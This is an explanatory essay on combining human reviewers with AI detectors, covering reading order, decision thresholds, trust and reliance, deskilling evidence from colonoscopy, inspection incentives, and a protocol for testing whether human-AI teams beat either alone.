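When a miss would be very harmful and there are enough reviewers, having people read first and the AI check afterwards is better. This order found the most cancers in ScreenTrustCAD. It also preserves a human judgement made without the AI's help, which the team needs to measure what people and the AI each miss. Someone has to review the AI's additions, or false alarms can cancel out much of the benefit.

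A safety net suits work in which the reviewer is already good and false alarms have serious consequences. It rarely interrupts her, so she has time to take each alert seriously. In PRAIM, the median reading took 99 seconds when the AI's score was high enough for an alert and 30 seconds for cases with neither a tag nor an alert. The extra minute adds little to the total reading time because it applies to only 1.5% of cases. But a safety net can't help with targets the AI rates as ordinary, and it doesn't reduce the number of cases the reviewer has to read.

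Showing marks during the first reading makes most sense when they reduce the reviewer's work, as boxes do in video, or when she can dismiss a bad mark at a glance. Otherwise, it is safer to show them only on high-risk cases, as in the MASAI trial.

These arrangements also need different thresholds. PRAIM's developers tuned one model for high recall, so that it would tag a case as normal only when cancer was very unlikely, and another for high precision, so that alerts would be rare and usually worth a second look. Radiologists received no advice on cases between the two thresholds.

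## How reviewers change when they work with the AI

Even with a sensible threshold and order of work, a team can do worse than planned because reviewers adjust to the AI. An annotator who has deleted a hundred bad boxes may start deleting good ones, and one whose AI rarely misses a face may stop looking for missed faces.

### Acting on flags and relaxing without them

In *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001), Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which means acting on a flag, from reliance, which means relaxing when there is no flag. A reviewer who complies too much accepts false alarms, and one who complies too little deletes real targets. A reviewer who relies too much on the AI leaves its misses in place, while one who relies too little wastes time on material the AI has already searched well.

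One would expect misses to reduce reliance and false alarms to reduce compliance, as when people ignore a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast. If the two effects were separate, the many false alarms of a high-recall AI would make reviewers doubt its flags but wouldn't change how carefully they searched the material it hadn't flagged.

In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had thirty-two students do a tracking task while monitoring a system for failures with the help of an imperfect alarm. An alarm that tended to miss failures seemed to reduce only reliance, while one prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance and hurt overall performance more.

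A likely reason is that people notice false alarms but can overlook misses. Once the students distrusted the alarm, they had to watch the system themselves, which took attention away from tracking. In a face search, relying less on the AI would also take time, but reviewers might catch some of its misses. The separation can also fail in the other direction. The translators described earlier accepted fewer of GPT-4's marks just after it missed an obvious error.

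### How much a flag should change the reviewer's mind

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, gives a standard for how much compliance and reliance an AI deserves. It treats what the reviewer sees as a single number, the strength of the evidence, which tends to be higher for targets than for other items. The two sets of values overlap, so she needs a bar above which she reports a target. We can express the bar as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the item were a target. The best bar is

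bar = (chance of no target / chance of a target) × (harm of a false alarm / harm of a miss)

A flag changes the chance that an item is a target, so the reviewer needs different decision thresholds for flagged and unflagged items. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give an example in which half the items are targets and a false alarm does half as much harm as a miss. The AI flags 79% of the targets and 42% of the other items.

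1. Without the AI, the chance of a target is 50%, and the bar is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.
2. After a flag, the chance rises to 65%, and the bar drops to 0.27.
3. With no flag, the chance falls to 27%, and the bar rises to 1.37.

A reviewer who is as good as the AI at telling targets from other items finds 88% of the targets with or without its help, but using the two bars cuts her false-alarm rate from 58% to 45%.

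The ratio between the bars depends only on the quality of the AI:

bar without a flag / bar with a flag = (recall × share of empty items left unflagged) / (miss rate × false-alarm rate)

The ratio here is about 5. It doesn't depend on the reviewer's skill or the harm of a miss, though the harm of a miss moves both thresholds together.

The same arithmetic shows how much reviewers can trust each kind of AI. Suppose AI A finds 83% of faces and flags 1% of empty places, while AI B finds 98% and flags 10%.

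| | Bar after a flag | Bar with no flag |
|---|---|---|
| AI A (high-precision) | 1/83 of the unaided bar | 6 times the unaided bar |
| AI B (high-recall) | 1/10 of the unaided bar | 45 times the unaided bar |

It makes sense for reviewers to comply more with AI A and rely more on AI B. An annotator who looks less carefully where AI B has flagged nothing is therefore responding sensibly to a good detector, even though she will leave some faces exposed.

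The model assumes that the reviewer examines flagged and unflagged places equally carefully and only asks for more evidence in the unflagged ones. In practice, she might not look at the unflagged places at all. Meyer and Kuchar cite an experiment suggesting that people examine a situation more carefully when there is an alert.

### Too much trust and too little

Meyer and Kuchar also calculated what happens when the gap between the two bars doesn't match the AI's quality. The table applies their model to a reviewer who is right 69% of the time alone. Half the items are targets, and both kinds of error are equally harmful. In the last column, she treats the weak AI as if it were the strong one, and vice versa.

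| | AI alone | Reviewer alone | Best possible team | Team with misplaced trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI | 60% | 69% | 71% | 64% |
| Strong AI | 84% | 69% | 85% | 77% |

Trusting the weak AI too much makes the team worse than the reviewer alone, and trusting the strong AI too little makes the team worse than the AI alone. In both pairings, even the best possible team is only one or two points better than its better member. The possible gain is larger when the reviewer and the AI are equally good. If both are right 69% of the time, the best possible team is right 74% of the time.

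In the experiments Meyer and Kuchar review, people usually adjusted their decision thresholds in the right direction but not far enough, so they undervalued good aids. They also overvalued useless ones, continuing to respond to warnings that were no better than chance. In one experiment, a cue improved people's detection only when it told them where to look, which favours boxes over a general warning that a frame contains a face.

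These calculations probably overstate what a real team can gain, because they assume that the human and the AI make independent errors when judging the same item. They also leave out effort. An AI that doesn't improve accuracy may still be useful if it saves work.

### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how 227 radiologists used an AI's predictions about chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Radiologists saw each X-ray with or without the AI's estimated probability of disease, and with or without the patient's clinical history. They then gave their own estimate of the probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Agarwal and colleagues scored these answers against the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

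The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's and they took 4% longer, but on average they weren't more accurate. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced their errors by 4%.

The AI's predictions had no effect on radiologists' performance on average, because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but got worse when it gave an intermediate probability. The predictions also helped when the radiologists had been unsure, but hurt when they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

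Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern by two errors in belief. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight. They also treated it as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. The model that best fitted their answers was

log odds with the AI = 0.88 × log odds without it + 0.26 × log of the AI's evidence

where the AI's evidence is its odds of disease divided by the usual odds for that condition. Suppose 15% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts the chance at 10% for this patient, and the AI says 40%. The AI's odds are 3.8 times the usual odds. If its evidence were new and she gave it full weight, she should move to 30%. The formula predicts 17%.

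But if the AI is reacting to the same faint shadow that she has already examined and dismissed, she should stay at 10%. In that case she has moved too far, even though she gave the AI too little weight. When the AI's estimates were between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own estimates, even though combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

The experiment used expert opinion as its answer key, although several other ways of building the key gave similar results. The radiologists saw a probability for the whole image rather than a mark on a suspicious spot, so the experiment is better evidence about how people judge a flag than about how they search.

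### Why inspection gets more expensive as the AI improves

Reviewers may also check less because checking rarely turns up an error. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes an argument by business-school professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that when an AI is nearly always right, a careful reviewer spends most of her effort confirming correct work. A firm then has to pay more to keep her careful, and it may reasonably decide to accept the AI's errors or to use a less reliable AI that keeps people alert.

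Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports Cachon's advice to make inspection faster and easier. This fits the argument because a reviewer needs less reward for a quicker check.

The mathematics is simple if she earns a reward for each item that ends up correct. Inspecting an item raises her expected pay only if the AI got it wrong and she catches the error, so it is worth her while when

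reward > cost of inspecting / (AI's error rate × chance of catching an error)

Suppose inspecting an item is worth 50 cents of effort to her and catches 80% of errors.

| AI's error rate | Reward needed per correct item |
|---|---|
| 10% | $6.25 |
| 1% | $62.50 |
| 0.1% | $625 |

The firm would have to pay this on nearly every item, because nearly every item is correct. Checking only a random sample doesn't help, because it makes rewards rarer without making the AI's errors more common. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that the required pay grows without limit under any scheme that rewards only accuracy, although their minimum for the most general schemes grows much more slowly than the pay in the table. The proof assumes that pay can't go below zero, which rules out fining a reviewer $60 for one missed error.

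With a high-recall AI, the reviewer still has plenty of false alarms to delete, so checking boxes regularly produces a correction. But when only two faces are missing from a long video, searching for them almost never does. A reward for accuracy would therefore be least effective at motivating the search for misses.

There is some evidence that people put in less effort when the AI is better. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave some of them AI recommendations of differing quality. According to Collins's summary in *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its advice blindly, while those with the weaker AI stayed more alert and improved with practice.

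Still, people check carefully for reasons other than money, so a radiologist who worries about missing a cancer may not behave like the worker in the model. Agarwal and colleagues offered a random subset of their radiologists a bonus for accuracy, and it made no significant difference to the results.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

If reviewers practise less when the AI helps, they may also get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

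*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres began using an AI that marks suspicious spots. Once they had the AI, the centres used it on some days and not on others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

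| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). It was still significantly lower after adjustment for patients' age and sex and for differences between doctors.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when working without the AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when an AI was marking polyps. This reduced eye movement would be reliance in Meyer's sense, and the habit might persist when the AI was off.

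But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors' heavier workload could have caused the fall. Poland had also suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres that started with the highest detection rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if their early rates had been partly luck.

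The results with the AI on are another reason for doubt. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% before the AI was introduced. In a separate trial, this AI raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken the rate from 28.4% to about 34%. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas for reasons that differences in age and sex don't explain. Or the doctors may have searched less carefully even with the AI on. The study doesn't include how long they spent inspecting the bowel, which might have helped to separate these explanations.

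If the loss of skill is real, it also affects how we read trials of these systems. Here, a trial comparing AI and non-AI days in the same months would show a gain of 2.9 points, even though both rates were below the original 28.4%.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

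| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times as high after AI as before, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but that estimate has a wide interval that overlaps this one.

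Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The AI also hadn't helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have come to depend on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the study, and their progress could have hidden some loss.

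*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Learning with AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who had learned with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. In the face-annotation study, only the group that had used the high-precision AI was slower than the others afterwards.

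### Remedies and how well they work

**Planted targets** can make inspection worthwhile for reviewers. Yin and colleagues propose giving reviewers some wrong AI output for which the employer knows the right answer, and paying a bonus for each error they correct. In the earlier example, if the employer plants an error in 5% of items, inspecting is worthwhile when the bonus is above $12.50, because the expected bonus per item at that level is 5% × 80% × $12.50, or 50 cents. The bonuses cost the employer about that much per item on average, however rarely the AI makes its own mistakes.

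The planted errors should match the behaviour the team wants to change. Adding a false box tests whether the annotator checks flags, while removing the AI's box from a real face tests whether she searches unflagged places. Removing boxes also gives her a better reason to search. Removing 5% of AI B's correct boxes leaves about 7 faces in 100 unboxed instead of 2, so her bar for unflagged places should fall from 45 times the unaided bar to about 13 times. The purpose here is to make her more alert, though this would distort the result if the planted targets were only meant to measure misses. Before publishing the video, the employer has to restore the removed boxes for any faces she didn't find.

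Reviewers shouldn't be able to recognise the planted errors without checking the work. Yin and colleagues suggest using real AI mistakes that people later corrected. Their evidence comes from proofs and simulations, so nobody yet knows how well the bonuses would work on real workers. In breast screening, planted cases without such bonuses did no better than a second reader, as described earlier.

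**A first pass without AI** keeps flags from influencing where the reviewer looks, but it may not fix how she uses them afterwards. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' designs, 35 radiologists judged 50 cases without the AI and then judged the same cases with it. The estimates of how radiologists misjudge the AI's evidence come partly from these readings, so forming their own opinions first evidently didn't prevent the errors.

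A reviewer may also be less careful on the first pass if she expects the AI to help later. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected help from an AI. A team can discourage this by scoring the first pass separately and having the AI check only a random part of the material, without telling the reviewer in advance which part. If a full first pass would take too long, she can do it on a sample of clips.

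**Periods of unaided work** are more clearly useful for testing reviewers' skills than for maintaining them, provided the team also measured its reviewers before the AI arrived. Prasanna Tambe, who co-directs Wharton's research on human-AI work, suggests taking the AI away from time to time to keep people in practice. But the Polish doctors already worked without AI on many days, and on those days their detection rate was lower than before AI was introduced. If the AI caused the fall, alternating days didn't prevent it.

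Feedback can show reviewers which flags to trust and where the AI tends to miss targets. It should cover false alarms and misses separately, because an overall accuracy figure doesn't show whether reviewers should follow the AI's flags less often or rely on it less to catch every target. A short course of feedback may not be enough. The Stall Catchers players practised on 40 clips and were given the right answers, yet most of those who answered a question about their AI's errors still didn't know which kind it tended to make.

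Feedback on every item can also backfire when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues found that people who received it increased the evidence they required before reporting a target more than others did. A reviewer who is mostly told there was no target has good reason to expect none next time. Feedback on planted targets partly avoids this problem because it always concerns a target that was present.

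Alex Moehring, one of the economists behind the radiology experiment, suggests that a slightly less accurate AI could produce a better team if it used information the reviewer doesn't have. The reviewer could then treat the AI's evidence as independent without counting the same information twice. For X-rays, the AI might use earlier test results instead of the image the reviewer sees. In a video search, a detector might use sound or footage from another camera.

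## Testing whether the team beats the human alone and the AI alone

Even a well-designed team can score below its own AI, because a reviewer who adds some targets the AI missed also deletes some it found. Before any test, a designer can work out how careful the reviewer has to be for the additions to outnumber the deletions.

### The recall condition

Let R be the AI's recall, a the share of its true candidates that the reviewer keeps (repairing a bad box counts as keeping it), and h the share of its misses that she finds. Then

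team recall = a × R + h × (1 − R)

This is higher than R only if she adds more targets than she deletes:

h × (1 − R) > (1 − a) × R

which is the same as

a > 1 − h × (1 − R) / R

Suppose she finds half of what the AI missed.

| AI's recall | Targets she adds, per 100 | Share of true candidates she must keep |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | more than 50% |
| 80% | 10 | more than 87.5% |
| 90% | 5 | more than 94.4% |
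| 98% | 1 | more than 99.0% |

An annotator can more easily worsen the results of a stronger AI, because there are fewer missed faces to add and more correct detections to delete by mistake. AI B, for example, found 98 of 100 faces. If the annotator adds one of the two missing faces but deletes one real face, the team still finds 98, the same as the AI alone.

The formula also shows where an improvement would help most. Suppose R is 90%, a is 95% and h is 50%. Raising a by one percentage point adds 0.9 points to the team's recall. Raising R by one point adds only a − h, or 0.45 points, because the reviewer would have found half of the extra targets anyway.

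*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) reports a similar result from a simulation of checks on American food-assistance payments. Staff reviewed the cases an AI flagged and also did some ordinary review of the rest. When the AI caught 60% of the detectable errors instead of 80%, 25 jurisdictions met their target. When staff corrected fewer of the flagged errors, 24 did. The difference is small, but the reason for it applies to other searches. Ordinary review could still catch an error the AI missed, while nobody looked again at a flagged case.

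Beating the human alone is a separate condition. Suppose that without the AI, the reviewer would find a share u of the targets it finds and a share v of those it misses. The team beats her when

(a − u) × R > (v − h) × (1 − R)

The left side is what she gains because the AI's flags stop her overlooking targets. The right side is what she loses by searching less carefully elsewhere. If R is 80%, u is 90% and v is 60%, she finds 84% of the targets alone. Suppose that with the AI, she keeps 97% of its true candidates. If h is 40%, the team finds 85.6% of the targets and beats both. If h drops to 20%, the team finds 81.6%, which is more than the AI finds alone but less than she does.

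### Precision is easier to improve

Now let r be the share of false alarms she rejects. If she adds no false alarms of her own, precision is certain to rise when

r > 1 − a

The reviewer only has to delete false candidates at a higher rate than real ones, which anyone who can tell them apart better than chance will do. With AI B, the same reviewer has to keep 99% of the real faces to improve recall.

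F1 allows more mistakes than recall does. An annotator who deletes one real target leaves F1 unchanged if she also deletes 2/F1 − 1 false alarms, which is 1.2 for AI B. If she deleted ten real faces and 13 false alarms on furniture, she would raise F1 from 0.899 to 0.903 and leave 12 faces exposed instead of two.

Some radiologists' results follow this pattern. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* tested three radiologists who checked children's X-rays for intussusception, a condition in which one part of the bowel slides into another.

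| | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 49.7% | 77.1% |
| AI alone | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Radiologists with the AI | 47.6% | 93.0% |

The team was better at clearing healthy children than the radiologists or the AI alone, but it found fewer of the sick ones than either did. The radiologists must have dismissed at least 42% of the cases the AI caught, because otherwise the team's recall would have been higher than its actual 47.6%.

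In *Deep Learning for Early Breast Cancer Detection on Contrast-Enhanced Breast MRI*, three radiologists looked for cancers of up to a centimetre. With an AI's help, their recall fell from 89.5% to 86.8%, while their precision rose from 72.9% to 83.2% and their F1 from 0.80 to 0.85. None of these changes was statistically significant.

### Why shared errors make h small

The more a reviewer's misses overlap with the AI's, the smaller h becomes. Let m be her own miss rate and φ the correlation between her misses and the AI's, where 0 means they are unrelated. Then

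h = 1 − m − φ × √( m × (1 − m) × R / (1 − R) )

Take a reviewer who misses 20% of targets and an AI that misses 10%.

| Correlation, φ | Targets both miss, per 100 | h | Share of true candidates she must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 80% | more than 91.1% |
| 0.41 | 6.9 | 31% | more than 96.6% |
| 0.60 | 9.2 | 8% | more than 99.1% |

The table's two higher correlations come from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). On a large set of questions, people's errors correlated at 0.41 with an AI model's, while two AI models' errors correlated at 0.60 with each other. These figures are for wrong answers rather than missed targets, so the table is only an illustration. Still, it shows how much an ordinary-looking correlation can reduce what a reviewer adds to the team, even if she seems good on her own.

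Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, found a similar gap with 4,800 noisy photographs. They estimated the correlation ρ between the confidence scores of two parties judging the same picture. It was about 0.4 for a person and an AI, about 0.7 for two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two AIs. In their model, combining two equally skilled parties makes the evidence stronger by a factor of

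√( 2 / (1 + ρ) )

Combining the judgements of two equally good judges gives evidence 1.20 times as strong as one judge's when the correlation between them (ρ) is 0.4, as for a person and an AI, and 1.08 times as strong when it is 0.7, as for two AIs. A person is therefore a better partner for an AI than a second AI of the same quality. At these correlations, though, the model implies that a person whose evidence is less than about four-fifths as strong as the AI's adds less than a second AI would. These results come from combining the two judgements with a formula, and a person who has to weigh the AI's opinion herself may do worse.

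The overlap also differs between human-AI pairs. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* looked at detection of bleeding in the brain. Only one of the three AIs significantly improved the recall of the more sensitive of two human readers, while two improved the other reader's. The hospital couldn't have learned from each AI's published accuracy figures which one suited which reader.

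Giving the reviewer information the AI doesn't have can reduce the overlap. In an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, people estimated house prices with the help of an AI that had used only tabular data. Those who also saw a photograph of the house beat both the AI alone and people working alone.

### What happened on average in past experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, teams scored 0.64 higher than humans alone but 0.23 lower than the better of the human alone and the AI alone (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

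The average combines opposite results, depending on whether the human or the AI was better alone. The team beat the human by 0.46 when the human was better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. Two tasks from one of the studies, which used equally accurate AIs, show this difference.

| | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

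Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A second possible explanation follows from the recall condition, since a stronger AI leaves people fewer errors to correct and more chances to overturn a correct answer.

The clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed fit this split. In the three where the team beat both the clinicians alone and the AI alone, the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate. In one of those four, on knee scans, radiologists who disagreed with the AI and kept their own opinion were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. The team scored 77%, and the AI alone scored 80%.

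The figure of −0.23 may slightly understate how well the teams did. The baseline is the score of whichever did better alone in the experiment, the human or the AI, so it includes some luck, especially when their scores are close. About 85% of the comparisons also came from tasks where people chose from a fixed set of answers rather than searching for targets. Researchers divided the work between the human and the AI in only three experiments. Those teams did slightly better than the better of the two alone, but the result could easily be due to chance.

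Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. Participants typically did 30 trials in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. Berger and colleagues estimate an average g of 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. When the AI also explained its answers, the average was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it.

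This objection is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. The interval for the difference between 0.12 and −0.17 just includes zero, and no experiment compared the same task with and without feedback. Feedback in a real search is also one-sided, because someone can soon tell an annotator that she deleted a real face, but nobody can tell her about a face that everyone missed.

The same pattern has persisted with newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Teams scored 0.53 higher than people alone but 0.35 lower than the human or the AI alone, whichever did better. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, compared with 451 for the first, so most researchers still don't test the AI by itself. Teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, but this result was exploratory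 and the experiments differed in many other ways. The AI agents may also have made mistakes, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

### Checking what an AI has written

Finding mistakes in an AI's output is another kind of search, and the AI is often more accurate at it than the people checking. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could still help decide if each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini was factually accurate. A second AI searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed.

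Jain and colleagues used a method called routing. They kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used people's verdicts for the other 280 sentences, instead of asking people to review everything.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Several people, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with a majority vote on the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
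| The same, but people saw evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

Routing worked because people scored higher than the AI on those 280 sentences, 71.3% to 60.5%. People would have lowered the AI's score on the other sentences.

When people saw the AI's verdict and reasoning, they did better on sentences the AI had judged correctly and worse on those it had got wrong. When they saw only search results and quotations from web pages, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly and didn't fall on those it had got wrong.

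Part of the final two-point gain may come from practice, because the people who saw the evidence worked in a later round and some had done the task before. In a still later round, people working without help scored 82.7%, up from 75.1%, and routing to them gave 90.3%. In that round, the evidence made no significant difference, and showing people everything, including the AI's confidence, made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues picked the 62% cutoff because it worked well on these same sentences, which makes the benefit of routing look slightly larger than it would on new ones.

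Routing helped much less in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a broader test by a different group from the face study. The tasks included answering science questions, reading long documents and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini alone was right on 68.9% of 952 test items, and a majority vote of people recruited online was right on 49.9%. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or about four items, better than GPT-5-mini alone. The study had almost no chance of showing that so small a gain was real.

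People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items, so perfect routing could have improved on the AI's accuracy by at most 8.9 percentage points. The routing rules achieved little of that gain because the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the deception tasks, its confidence predicted which answers were wrong no better than chance.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers on the items where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the items the AI got right and by a non-significant 5.3 points on the items it got wrong. The paper calls this over-reliance. But accuracy didn't fall on the items the AI got wrong, so the result is better evidence that the AI helped mainly when it was right than that it did harm.

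Another method split each problem into parts and gave people the parts the AI was unsure of. This helped with long documents but failed completely on deception, because dividing the work helps only if someone is still assigned to look for the target. When given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the AI produced subtasks about gardening and none about whether anyone was lying.

The follow-up by Shi and colleagues had more room for improvement, since people and the AI were almost equally accurate (62.5% and 65.3%). Three-person panels were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of 3,957 items. But across 260 combinations of tasks and methods, even the routing rule that did best on the test scored an average of 0.3 points below people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

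The team probably could not have gained all of that 12.7%, because a person who guesses will sometimes be right when the AI is wrong, and no rule can predict when. If every item had been a yes-or-no question, tossing a coin would have produced a figure of about 17%.

The effect of assistance is easier to interpret. Here is what happened when people saw three possible answers from the AI, in random order.

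| | Working alone | With the AI's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the AI was right | 76% | 84% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Overall accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% |

In a search, the equivalent would be a rise in *a* and a fall in *h*. People had lost nearly half of their ability to correct the AI, but the overall figure barely moved, so someone who looked only at that figure would conclude that the assistance did nothing. The comparison wasn't a randomised experiment, but a second form of assistance had a similar effect.

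### A test protocol

The test needs three arms: people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. All three should use the same items, because a small difference in difficulty could outweigh the difference between the arms. Reviewers shouldn't see an item twice, since they may remember it. One solution is to divide the items into two sets. Half the reviewers do the first set with the AI and the second without it, and the other half do the reverse. Within each half, some should start with the AI and some without, so that practice and fatigue affect both of the arms with people equally.

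The AI alone should be tested at the threshold that works best without human review. Comparing the team only with an AI tuned to work with a reviewer overstates how much the reviewer helps. In the face-blurring study, the high-recall team should therefore be compared with the high-precision AI, and the team did achieve a higher F1 than that AI.

Before anyone sees a result, the people running the test should write down their main measure, the smallest gain worth having, and what they will do if recall and precision move in opposite directions. For face blurring, the rule might be that the team's recall must be no lower than the AI's and at least two points higher than the annotators' recall when they work alone, with the team taking no more than 45 minutes per clip. Whoever prepares the answer key shouldn't know which arm of the test a finding came from.

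Targets should be about as common in the test as in ordinary work, because people miss more of them when they are rare. Prevalence can affect AI reviewers too. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked financial briefs written by another AI and had information on how often they contained errors. In 96% of its reviews it looked up either every figure or none, and it switched from none to all at an error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%. A test at 5% could therefore show such a reviewer checking every figure, even though it would check none at 2%.

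A test at realistic prevalence has to be large. The team's recall differs from the AI's only because of targets that the reviewer adds or deletes. Suppose there are 1,000 targets and the AI finds 950. Reviewers add 20 and delete 8. If additions and deletions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time, so there is fair evidence that the team is better. With 100 targets, the same rates would give two additions and perhaps one deletion, which is almost no evidence either way. At a prevalence of 1%, 1,000 targets means 100,000 items. Few teams can review that many in a separate test, but they can mix known targets into several months of ordinary work, as the mammography researchers did.

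For each target, the record should show whether the AI, people working alone, and the team each found it. These results are enough to calculate a, h, u and v. If h is low in the team and v is low for people alone, people can't see what the AI misses, and a different AI or a different kind of reviewer might help. If v is high but h is low, people can find the targets the AI misses but stop doing so when they have the AI, so the workflow should change.

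Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose a similar audit for hospitals to run before doctors start using a language model. In their example of 1,000 cases, doctors are wrong in 9.5%, the model is wrong in 7.5%, and both are wrong in 1.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases, so the actual overlap is about twice the expected rate. They suggest rejecting a model if the overlap exceeds 1.2 times the expected rate.

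That limit would be hard to apply. By their own calculation, a doctor and a model with truly independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. The ratio can also be misleading. In the example, doctors still correctly judge 60 of the 75 cases the model gets wrong, so h is 80%, with an interval of roughly 70% to 87%. Knowing h is more useful than knowing that the overlap is double, and h takes far fewer cases to estimate.

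Every arm that includes people needs a record of their hours, including time spent searching where the AI flagged nothing. Shi and colleagues found that some forms of help made people much slower without consistently making them more accurate. Analyzing groups of reviewers separately is also useful if the plan specifies it beforehand. In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, six radiologists found 61% of liver lesions both with and without an AI. With the AI, the three senior radiologists improved from 58% to 60%, while the three junior ones dropped from 65% to 62%.

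The result applies to one version of the AI and to reviewers with a certain amount of experience, so the team should repeat the test when either changes substantially. Amoei and colleagues recommend a new audit after any important update, because an update can make a model more accurate on average but less helpful to reviewers. If the team keeps the test items, it can run the new AI on them with little effort. If the new AI misses different targets from the old one, the team should repeat the test with reviewers.

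Suppose an AI finds 80% of targets. A reviewer keeps 97% of the targets it finds and catches half of those it misses, so the team's recall is 87.6%. An update then raises the AI's recall to 90%, but the targets it still misses are harder, and the reviewer catches only a fifth of them. If she still keeps 97% of the targets the AI finds, the team's recall rises to 89.3%, which is lower than the 90% the AI would reach alone.
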